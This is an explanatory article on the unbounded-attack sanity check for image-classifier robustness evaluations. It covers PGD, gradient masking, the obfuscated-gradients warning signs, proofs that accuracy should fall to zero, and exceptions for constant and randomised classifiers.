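# Unbounded adversarial attacks as a check on robustness evaluations

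## Adversarial attacks, gradient masking and the origin of the test

The unbounded-attack test is a sanity check on experiments that measure how well an image classifier withstands deliberate tampering with its inputs. Such experiments usually report the classifier's accuracy under an attack that may change each image only slightly. The test repeats the attack with a limit so loose that any image can become any other. The attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it stays above zero, the attack has missed an easy solution, so its failure to find a harder one within a small limit is only weak evidence that the classifier's defence works. The argument dates from 2017, and researchers still run the test in 2026.

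### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each of a fixed set of classes. It then converts the logits into probabilities and outputs the class with the highest probability. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers in this field also often use MNIST, which holds handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which holds larger photographs in many more classes.

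An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural input x, a distance D and a small number ε, called the perturbation budget, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The budget keeps the change small enough that the true class stays the same, so a changed answer must be an error.

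Most work uses either the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 distance, which is the straight-line distance over all pixel values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel value of 0.500 may move to between 0.469 and 0.531, and every other value may change by as much at the same time. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full amount, the ℓ2 distance is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of that size would also let the attacker concentrate the whole change on a handful of pixels.

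True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks the evaluators ran. Papers also report an attack success rate, which depends on which inputs they include. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack flips 45 of those. Measured robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% on the 90 images first classified correctly, and 55% on all 100 if the 10 initial errors count as successes.

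### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with full access to the model (a white-box attacker) can compute how the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, responds to each pixel. The gradient is the list of those responses. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, moves every pixel once, by the whole budget, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

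xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

where y is the true label, L the loss, α the step size, and Π the projection, which returns any value that has left the allowed region to the nearest permitted one.

Suppose PGD has a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.010. One pixel started at 0.500, and earlier steps have moved it to 0.525. The loss gradient at that pixel is +0.3, which has sign +1, so the next step takes the value to 0.535. That is 0.035 from the start, so the projection brings it back to 0.531. A neighbouring pixel with a gradient of −0.002 moves down by the same 0.010, since the formula keeps only the sign. A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not move. A defence that flattens the gradient to zero can therefore stall PGD without removing any adversarial examples.

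### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

An attack that finds an adversarial example within the budget shows that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because the search may have missed an example. For a deterministic model, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound can be loose. Computing the true figure would mean checking every permitted change, which Carlini and colleagues describe as usually intractable.

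Mądry and colleagues' results show the bound tightening as stronger attacks are run on the same network. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method known as adversarial training, and attacked it at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, another of their networks scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points.

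Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) found much larger gaps than these in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient from the model because it estimates one by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points. It cut the accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet from 75% to 0% at a budget of 2/255, and that of a randomised defence from 36% to below 1%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues held up, with accuracy just under 47%.

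Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true risk and its measured risk. They suggest that anyone judging a new defence ask whether the evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had them. This is hard to answer at a budget of 8/255, because nobody knows how many such inputs exist. An unbounded budget removes this difficulty because adversarial inputs then certainly exist.

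### Gradient masking and its three designed forms

The most common reason for a large gap is gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples even though they exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), where the simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar stored image. Its output changes only in jumps, and between jumps the gradient is zero, so an attack has no direction to follow.

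An attacker can get around this by training a smooth substitute model on the target's answers, attacking the substitute, and using the resulting images on the target. One experiment in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* applied this method to an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. FGSM with a budget of 0.4, run directly on the network, made it misclassify 43.29% of the attacked images. The same attack run on the substitute made the network misclassify 71.25%. The attack worked better with only the network's labels than with its gradients, so those gradients must have pointed in the wrong direction.

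In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design and sorted it into three forms.

Shattered gradients arise when a defence includes an operation with no derivative, or one whose computed derivative is wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.62 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. Moving the pixel between these values doesn't change the network's output, and the gradient is zero until the value crosses 0.7 and the code changes.

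Stochastic gradients occur when a defence uses randomness. One ImageNet defence enlarges each image to a random size and pads it with a random border before classifying it. Each gradient the attacker computes applies to one random choice of size and border, so a step that helps against that choice may not help against the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients are typical of defences that run a network many times, for instance to "purify" an image before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes together. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 10¹⁷. An optimiser can't use gradients that small or that large.

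### The 2018 study and its five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one in part. They used BPDA, which replaces an unusable gradient with that of a similar smooth function; EOT, which averages gradients over a defence's randomness; and a change of variables for gradients that vanish or explode.

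| Defence | Gradient problem | Data | Budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | ℓ2, smallest in the original evaluation | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
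| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.005 (averaged per pixel) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 16% |

Defense-GAN was the one partial break, with the attack succeeding on 45% of inputs. The original evaluations had reported much higher accuracy than the new attack left. PixelDefend's designers had reported 46%, which the new attack reduced to 9%. The designers of random resizing had reported 32.8% on images first classified correctly, which it reduced to zero. The low accuracy of cascade adversarial training does not count as a break, because its designers had already run a strong attack and claimed little more.

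From this experience Athalye and colleagues drew up five signs that a defence is obfuscating its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to correct its course, so if it loses it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more, so the extra information (the gradient) must be misleading.
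- An unbounded attack does not reach 100% success. With no effective limit on the change, any classifier that does not give every input the same answer should have 0% accuracy.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Blind search, even with the 100,000 or more tries per image that they recommend, should not beat a search with directions.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate. Every change that the smaller budget permits, the larger one permits too.

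Four of the signs compare two attacks or two budgets, and such a comparison can look normal even when both results come from weak attacks. The correct result for the unbounded attack is a fixed number that the evaluator knows in advance.

Athalye and colleagues claimed only that every obfuscating defence they knew of showed at least one of the signs on their list. Other researchers took the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, until Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

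### From a remark to a checklist

The reasoning behind the third sign predates the 2018 study, which made it a routine check. Mądry and colleagues had used it in 2017 to discredit one evaluation, in *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015). That paper tested how hard it was to make new adversarial examples for its networks, using only FGSM over a range of budgets, and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey and so fool any classifier. FGSM misses the grey image because it moves every pixel by the same large amount and produces only one candidate, whether or not that candidate fools the classifier.

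Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye and Mądry, published their checklist in February 2019. It includes the idea twice under "common severe flaws", the errors most likely to invalidate a result. One item is that accuracy under a "high" budget should fall to random guessing, again because of the grey image. The other is to plot measured robust accuracy against the budget, in an accuracy-perturbation curve that extends far enough to reach 100% attack success. This second item includes the advice to "perform an unbounded attack", and here the reason is that the attacker can always replace the input with a real instance of another class.

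The diagnosis had also changed slightly, from the defence defeating the unbounded attack in some subtle way, and perhaps not adding robustness, in 2018 to the evaluator applying the attack incorrectly in 2019. The two readings are compatible, since an attack that ignores a defence's masking is badly applied, but the later one also covers bugs and bad settings. Carlini and colleagues warned against following their list mechanically. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and included each one because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed.

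Evaluators have since used the test in several forms. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses PGD without the projection step, and accuracy did not reach 0% for a defence called Adversarial Interpolation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, set the budget to 255/255, the full pixel range. A ResNet-20 network still had 16% accuracy under one iterative attack, so the researchers concluded that its gradients were masked and reworked their attack. The most recent case, *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), requires PGD with a budget of 3 and 40 steps to fool the model before a robustness claim is accepted. All 50 of its evaluated rows passed, but only one input was checked per row, so the requirement could detect only gross failures. Evaluators also still use the other warning signs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares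 SPSA with PGD across a range of models and reports gradient masking in one type.

### Unbounded attacks and unrestricted adversarial examples

The similar term "unrestricted adversarial example" has a different meaning: an adversarial input that need not stay close to a fixed input. Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, proposed attacks that do not start from an existing image. They trained a generative model to produce images of a chosen class and searched its output for images that a target classifier got wrong. Human evaluators then confirmed that the images belonged to the chosen class. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, planned a contest on the same principle, in which attackers could submit any image that a panel of human judges unanimously labelled as either a bird or a bicycle.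 *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) still uses the term this way, distinguishing "unrestricted" adversarial examples from "bounded" ones, which stay close to a fixed input.

Unbounded attacks and unrestricted adversarial examples differ in how the correct label is decided. An unbounded attack starts from a labelled test image and keeps that label however much the image changes. If the attacker turns a cat into a perfect picture of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the evaluation records an error. In the contest of Brown and colleagues, the judges would label the finished picture a dog and mark the classifier right. A flawless classifier would therefore score 0% under an unbounded attack and 100% on unrestricted adversarial examples. The score on unrestricted adversarial examples would measure robustness, whereas the score under an unbounded attack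 measures the attack and is useful only because it is known in advance that it should be 0%.

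## Why accuracy must fall to zero, and at what perturbation size

An unbounded attack should reduce accuracy to 0%, and the short proof of this needs only one assumption about the classifier. The proof also gives the perturbation size at which an attack becomes unbounded, which is 1 under the ℓ∞ distance and depends on the image size under ℓ2. At half that perturbation size, accuracy can still be above zero, but it cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes.

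### Robust accuracy as a function of the budget

Take a classifier f that always gives the same answer to the same image, and images made up of d numbers between 0 and 1. (Models that answer partly at random, or that may decline to answer, need separate treatment.) For a test set of images x with true labels y, true robust accuracy at budget ε is

R(ε) = share of pairs (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for every valid image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

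At ε = 0 the only permitted x′ is x itself, so R(0) is ordinary accuracy. An image that the model already misclassifies never counts towards R(ε), because the attacker can leave it unchanged. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls R(ε) "astuteness". *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plots 1 − R(ε) against ε.

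R(ε) never rises as ε grows. Every image within 0.1 of x is also within 0.2 of x, so a model that answers correctly throughout the larger region also does so throughout the smaller one. Any test image that counts towards R(0.2) therefore also counts towards R(0.1).

Measured robust accuracy can break this rule because evaluators often run a separate search at each budget, and the search at 0.2 may miss an adversarial example that the search at 0.1 found. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, avoid the problem by recording how far the attack had to move each image before the model misclassified it. For each distance, they then count the images that needed a larger move. The resulting curve cannot rise, and they expect it to approach zero.

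*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports an accuracy curve that falls to zero, as it should. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 44.83% at a budget of 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255, 8.12% at 64/255 and 0% at a final budget printed as 255/25. The printed budget is probably a misprint for 255/255, but either value covers the whole pixel range.

### The proof for a budget of 1

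Suppose f gives at least two different labels. Then R(1) = 0 under the ℓ∞ distance.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so any two valid images are within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 of each other. Since f gives at least two labels, for any test image x with true label y there is some image z that f labels as something other than y. The attacker can submit z in place of x, and f then gives a wrong answer, so x does not count towards R(1). This holds for every test image, so R(1) is zero.

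The assumption excludes only constant models, which give every input the same label. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) also excludes them from its definition of robustness, the average change needed to alter a prediction, because no change alters a constant model's prediction.

An evaluator can confirm the assumption by running the model on the test set and finding two images with different predicted labels. Those two images are enough for an unbounded attack that reduces accuracy to zero. Suppose the model labels image A "cat" and image B "dog". The attacker replaces every test image whose true label is "cat" with B, and every other test image with A. Every prediction then differs from the original image's true label, and the attack uses no gradients. If unbounded PGD leaves accuracy at 16%, it is weaker than this attack.

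### The proof for a budget of 0.5

At ε = 0.5 the attacker can no longer turn every image into every other image, but can still turn any image into solid grey. Every pixel value in the grey image is 0.5, and no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from that.

The classifier has to give the grey image some label, say "frog". Every test image that does not show a frog can then become an image that the classifier calls a frog, so none of them counts towards R(0.5). Only the frogs can survive. Whichever label the grey image gets,

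R(0.5) ≤ share of the largest class in the test set

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so the ceiling is 10%. The largest class in the MNIST test set is the digit one, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so the ceiling there is 11.35%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, cites the grey-image argument against a reported accuracy of about 92.66% at ε = 0.5.

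Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Maho and colleagues argue that adversarial images should do the same. This scale has no exact midpoint, since level 128 is 128 steps from black and 127 from white. An attack therefore needs a budget of at least 128/255, or about 0.502, to turn every stored image into the same grey.

The grey-image proof also shows why two items in the checklist of Carlini and colleagues are compatible. Random guessing at high distortion and 100% success for an unbounded attack apply to different budgets. A classifier that answers "frog" to every image except a completely white one, which it calls "ship", has an ordinary accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.5, an attacker cannot turn a frog photograph white if any of its pixel values is below 0.5, so the classifier keeps its 10% if every frog photograph has such a value. At ε = 1,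 the attacker can replace every frog photograph with the white image, and accuracy falls to zero.

A measured accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 can therefore be correct at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 1 it shows that the attack has failed. The ceiling at ε = 0.5 equals random guessing only when the classes are balanced. If 70% of a test set belongs to one class, the ceiling is 70%, even with ten classes.

### The same thresholds under ℓ2

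Under ℓ2, the valid images farthest apart are opposites, such as solid black and solid white. They differ by 1 in each of their d values, so they are √d apart, and an attack with a budget of √d is unbounded. That budget is 28 for an MNIST image, which has 28 × 28 = 784 values, and about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

A uniform grey image differs from any other image by at most 0.5 in each value, so its ℓ2 distance is at most √d/2, which is 14 for MNIST and about 27.7 for CIFAR-10. At these budgets, accuracy under attack is again at most the share of the largest class.

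Solid black can be a better common image than grey under ℓ2. An MNIST digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones is 14 away from solid grey but only 10 away from solid black, since √100 = 10. If no digit in the test set were farther than this from solid black, the ceiling would already apply at a budget of 10.

These thresholds assume pixel values from 0 to 1 and a plain ℓ2 distance. Maho and colleagues divide the ℓ2 distance by √d and work on the 0–255 scale, so in their units the unbounded budget is 255 for an image of any size. They also point out that some models take inputs scaled from −1 to 1 or from −3 to 3. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 covers only half of the first range and a sixth of the second.

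### A tighter ceiling from neighbouring images

The √d threshold covers the worst case, in which a black image has to become a white one. Most test images have a much closer neighbour from another class. If the model gives an image z a label other than y, and z is at distance δ from x, then the model is not robust at x for any budget of δ or more, because the attacker can submit z. R(ε) is therefore at most the share of test images whose nearest such z is more than ε away.

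For a reasonably accurate model, the dataset's labels are a good guide to these neighbours. Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9. A model that classifies those neighbours correctly can have at most 50% accuracy at a budget of 9, about a third of the full diagonal.

Risse and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest image of another class in several datasets. The table gives the smallest and largest values they found, alongside the thresholds calculated from the image size. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images, and the German traffic signs are photographs of 43 kinds of road sign.

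| Data | Any image to any other (ℓ2) | Any image to grey (ℓ2) | Nearest other class (ℓ2) | Nearest other class (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 14 | 3.03 to 10.18 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 27.7 | 3.61 to 18.57 | 0.27 to 0.70 |
| German traffic signs | 55.4 | 27.7 | 0.90 to 19.54 | 0.07 to 0.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 110.9 | 55.4 | 5.24 to 47.49 | 0.27 to 0.71 |

Every sampled CIFAR-10 image could be changed into an image of another class within an ℓ2 budget of 18.57 or an ℓ∞ budget of 0.70. A model that labels those other images correctly must therefore have 0% accuracy on the sample at either budget, well before the attack is formally unbounded. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ budget needed is close to the full pixel range. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so changing one digit into another usually means flipping at least one pixel completely.

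Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive a stricter limit for problems with two classes. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are δ apart, the image halfway between them is δ/2 from each. The classifier gives that midpoint one label, so it can correctly classify at most one of the pair when an attacker can perturb each image by up to δ/2.

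Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…*, extend this to any number of classes. They link two images of different classes whenever some altered image is within the budget of both. A deterministic classifier can protect only a set of images with no links between them, so the largest such set gives the best possible robust accuracy. Suppose a dog image is linked to a cat image and a frog image, which are not linked to each other. The best classifier protects the cat and the frog but not the dog, so its robust accuracy is two thirds.

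At ε = 0.5 every image can reach grey, so each image has a link to every image of another class. The largest set without links is then the largest class, which gives the grey-image ceiling as a special case. This ceiling never falls further, even at ε = 1, because a model that always predicts one class stays correct on every image of that class. Lowering the ceiling from 10% to 0% requires knowing that the model being tested predicts more than one label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such limits beyond a simple count of right and wrong answers.

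The ceiling on robust accuracy can drop suddenly. In Risse and colleagues' MNIST sample, the closest digits of different classes are 0.88 apart under ℓ∞, so digits of different classes can't be perturbed into the same image with a budget below 0.44. The ceiling is 100% up to that point, but only about 11% at 0.5.

Overlap between classes does not limit robust accuracy at the budgets researchers normally use. Yang and colleagues searched the whole CIFAR-10 training set and found no two images of different classes closer than 0.212 under ℓ∞. An attacker therefore needs a budget of at least 0.106, more than three times 8/255, to turn two such images into the same input. They prove that below this budget a perfectly robust classifier for the training images exists. It gives each input the label of the nearest training image. Moving a training image by 0.1, for example, leaves it at most 0.1 from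 its own class and at least 0.112 from every other, so its label stays the same.

Calculations of this kind therefore cannot refute an accuracy reported at 8/255. But real networks fall far short of the ceiling. Risse and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy fell to about 40% at 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Dai and colleagues used a form of adversarial training on three CIFAR-10 classes, and their network's error rate was around 60% at an ℓ2 budget where the best possible classifier would make almost no errors. A working attack on a real network should therefore usually reduce accuracy to 0% well before the budget at which the proof requires it.

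### What a non-zero result proves

The inference from an unbounded attack that leaves some accuracy has five steps:

1. The model is deterministic and gives at least two different labels.
2. The budget allows the attacker to turn any test image into any valid image.
3. Every test image therefore has an adversarial example, and true robust accuracy is 0%.
4. Measured accuracy under the attack is above 0%.
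5. For each image that the model still classifies correctly, the attack has therefore missed an adversarial example that exists.

An evaluator can check the model, the perturbation budget and the measured accuracy directly, and the conclusion follows logically from them. It holds for any architecture, defence or attack.

Measured accuracy under an unbounded attack is also the exact share of images for which the attack missed an adversarial example. True risk is 100%, so Uesato and colleagues' "obscurity" (true risk minus measured risk) equals the measured accuracy. On the ResNet-20 network in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the attack missed adversarial examples for 16% of the images. At ε = 0.5, the evaluator can calculate only a minimum for this share. If accuracy there is 30% on ten balanced classes, the attack missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of the images.

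The proof does not support the claim that the defence masks its gradients or that its reported accuracy at a small budget is too high, though evaluators usually want to conclude both. Athalye and colleagues infer only that the attack "is not performing optimally" and needs improvement.

Gradient masking can keep accuracy above zero under an unbounded attack, but so can bugs and bad attack settings. PGD with 20 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 40/255, or about 0.157, even when the nominal budget is 1. The attack is therefore bounded in practice, and it could fail against a model that doesn't mask its gradients.

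Other evidence can make masking a more likely explanation. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, the defence Adversarial Interpolation kept some accuracy under unbounded PGD. Its accuracy was also much lower under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, than under one-step FGSM, as one would expect if the gradients were misleading. A second defence, Feature Scatter, had the same large drop, but the study reports remaining accuracy under unbounded attack only for Adversarial Interpolation, so the two signs evidently don't have to occur together.

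A failed unbounded-attack test also makes it likely, but not certain, that the accuracy measured at a smaller budget is wrong. For example, an attack that returns every image unchanged fails the test on any model with nonzero accuracy on unmodified images. But if the model is fully robust at 8/255, the same attack gives the correct accuracy at that budget, because there are no adversarial examples to find.

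If an unbounded attack leaves accuracy above zero, it removes most of the reason to believe the robust accuracy measured with the same attack at a smaller perturbation size. The only evidence for that accuracy was that the attack had searched for adversarial examples and not found them, and it has now also failed to find them when it could change the input into any image with another label.

### The objection that the picture has changed

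A natural objection is that the test penalises correct answers, since a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong even when the attacker has replaced the cat image with a real photograph of a dog.

The answer depends on what counts as a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions, according to what the model's answer on the altered image must differ from:

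| The answer on the altered image differs from | Name of the definition | A perfect model answers "dog" when a cat becomes a dog |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer on the original image | Prediction change | Attack succeeds |
| The true label of the original image | Corrupted instance | Attack succeeds |
| The true label of the altered image | Error region | Attack fails |

The definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter the true class, so papers on small budgets can often leave unstated which one they use. With an unbounded budget, the change can alter the true class, and the definitions can disagree.

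The objection relies on the error-region definition, and it is correct about how a model ought to behave. Diochnos and colleagues recommend that definition for general use, but it is hard to apply in an experiment. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that altered images usually come without labels, so there is no automatic way to check whether the model's answer is right. Many altered images have no true class. A solid grey square shows neither a cat nor a dog, and Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 under ℓ∞ already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

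The unbounded-attack test uses the corrupted-instance definition because, under that definition, a successful attack should reduce accuracy to 0% for both good and poor models. A score of 0% is therefore no criticism of the model. Under the error-region definition, a perfect model would score 100% at any budget and a poor one would score lower, so an evaluator could not tell whether a high score came from a good model or a failed attack.

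A model that kept its original answer under very large changes would be a bad one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) studied an MNIST model with a mathematical guarantee of 87% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. This is consistent with the ceilings above, because digits of different classes hardly conflict until about 0.44. The researchers altered test digits by hand within the same budget to try to make people see a different digit, and succeeded with 88% of the digits. The guarantee still held, so the model mostly kept the original label, and it agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the altered images.

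## Models and inputs for which zero is the wrong target

The proof that an unbounded attack must reduce accuracy to zero assumes that the model is deterministic and gives at least two different labels, and that the attacker can submit any valid image. If any of these assumptions fails, the correct accuracy may be above zero, and an evaluator who expects zero will wrongly conclude that a working attack has failed. In most of these cases, the evaluator can still calculate the correct accuracy.

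### Constant classifiers

A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so no attack can change its answer. Its accuracy at any budget is therefore the share of the test set in that class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes such a model as "trivially perturbation-robust" at the expense of its usefulness.

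A classifier can become constant by accident, for instance when training collapses or a bug feeds the network the same blank image every time. This shows up as an accuracy that equals one class's share of the test set and is the same at every attack budget, including zero.

### Targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one label chosen in advance. With an unbounded budget, a targeted attack should succeed every time if the model gives the target label to at least one valid image, because the attacker can submit that image. If the model never gives that label, the success rate is 0% at every budget, even if the attack works correctly.

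Some models have labels they can never output. A network's last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. Suppose the weights for class 4 are the average of the weights for classes 1, 2 and 3. The logit for class 4 is then always the average of the other three, so it can never be the highest. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) studied this problem in language models, where it can arise because there are more possible outputs than features, and found that it was rare. A CIFAR-10 network has only ten classes and normally many more features, so this cause does not apply.

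*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that some architectures, including GPT-style transformers, can produce any output given the right input, for almost any weights. This does not settle whether an image classifier can produce every label, because the result allows inputs of any size, not just values between 0 and 1, and does not extend to simple two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation. An evaluator can avoid the question by targeting only labels that the model assigns to at least one test input.

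### Randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier may give different answers to the same image. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a fixed set of adversarial examples is then no longer meaningful, since an altered image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. The natural alternative is to measure the probability of a correct answer. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), the attacker looks for the change that maximises the model's expected error.

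Let p(y | x′) be the probability that the model gives label y to image x′. An unbounded attacker can choose any x′, so the best attack on an image of class y brings the probability of a correct answer down to the minimum of p(y | x′) over all valid images. Expected accuracy therefore has a floor:

floor = Σ (share of class y in the test set) × min p(y | x′)

where the sum runs over the classes. For a deterministic model with at least two labels, every minimum is 0 and so is the floor.

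No attack can push expected accuracy below 2% for a model that guesses uniformly at random among ten classes 20% of the time and otherwise uses an ordinary deterministic classifier. Even on an image that the ordinary classifier gets wrong, the model has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 probability of guessing the right class. On 1,000 test images, a perfect attack would leave about 20 correct answers, and the count would usually fall between 11 and 29 by chance.

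A model that ignores the image and answers at random has an accuracy floor of 10%, even though it gives all ten labels. For a randomised model, finding two different labels on the test set is therefore not enough to show that zero is the right target, because the label probabilities have to change with the image.

Most randomised defences have a much lower floor than these examples. If a defence resizes images at random but classifies a certain dog photograph as a dog at every size, the attacker can replace every cat image with that photograph, and accuracy on cats falls to zero. If the model classifies some image as a cat in 3% of random draws, the floor for cats is at most 3%. Evaluators can estimate this bound by running the model many times on unmodified images of other classes.

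### Counting an error in any of several draws

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model with probability p of being right on an image is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. An evaluation that runs the model several times and counts any wrong answer as a failure will therefore report an accuracy far below the floor. The table shows the effect on the model that answers at random 20% of the time, assuming its ordinary classifier is 90% accurate on unmodified images.

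| Scoring rule | Accuracy if the attack changes nothing | Accuracy under a perfect unbounded attack |
|---|---|---|
| One new draw per image | 74% | 2% |
| Correct in all of 10 draws | 12.4% | Practically 0% |
| Correct in all of 50 draws | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| Most common answer in 50 draws | 90% | Practically 0% |

With 50 draws, an attack that returns every image unchanged appears to reduce accuracy to zero, so it passes the unbounded-attack test. An iterative attack that stops at the first wrong answer has the same flaw, because a run of 100 steps includes up to 100 chances for the model to misclassify the image.

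Lucas and colleagues treat repeated attempts as a real threat, because an attacker who can easily resubmit an image needs only one error. Counting any error is a reasonable way to measure that threat, but the evaluator should then score unmodified images the same way. Otherwise the evaluation counts mistakes that the model makes without an attack as successes for the attack.

The scoring rule matters when evaluating diffusion defences, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) re-examined an attack called DiffAttack, whose designers had reported an accuracy of 46.88% on CIFAR-10. When Du and colleagues ran it and combined the model's outputs over 50 draws for each saved image, accuracy was 61.57%. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap,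 because accuracy on unattacked images also differed between the two evaluations (87.50% and 93.33%). Du and colleagues' own attack, which uses exact gradients, reduced accuracy to 42.75%.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports three accuracy figures for a diffusion defence under one attack: an average of 28.1% over the later iterations, a minimum of 21.9%, and a worst-case estimate of 14.1%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) scores its attacks on fresh noise draws, so a lucky draw during the search does not improve an attack's score.

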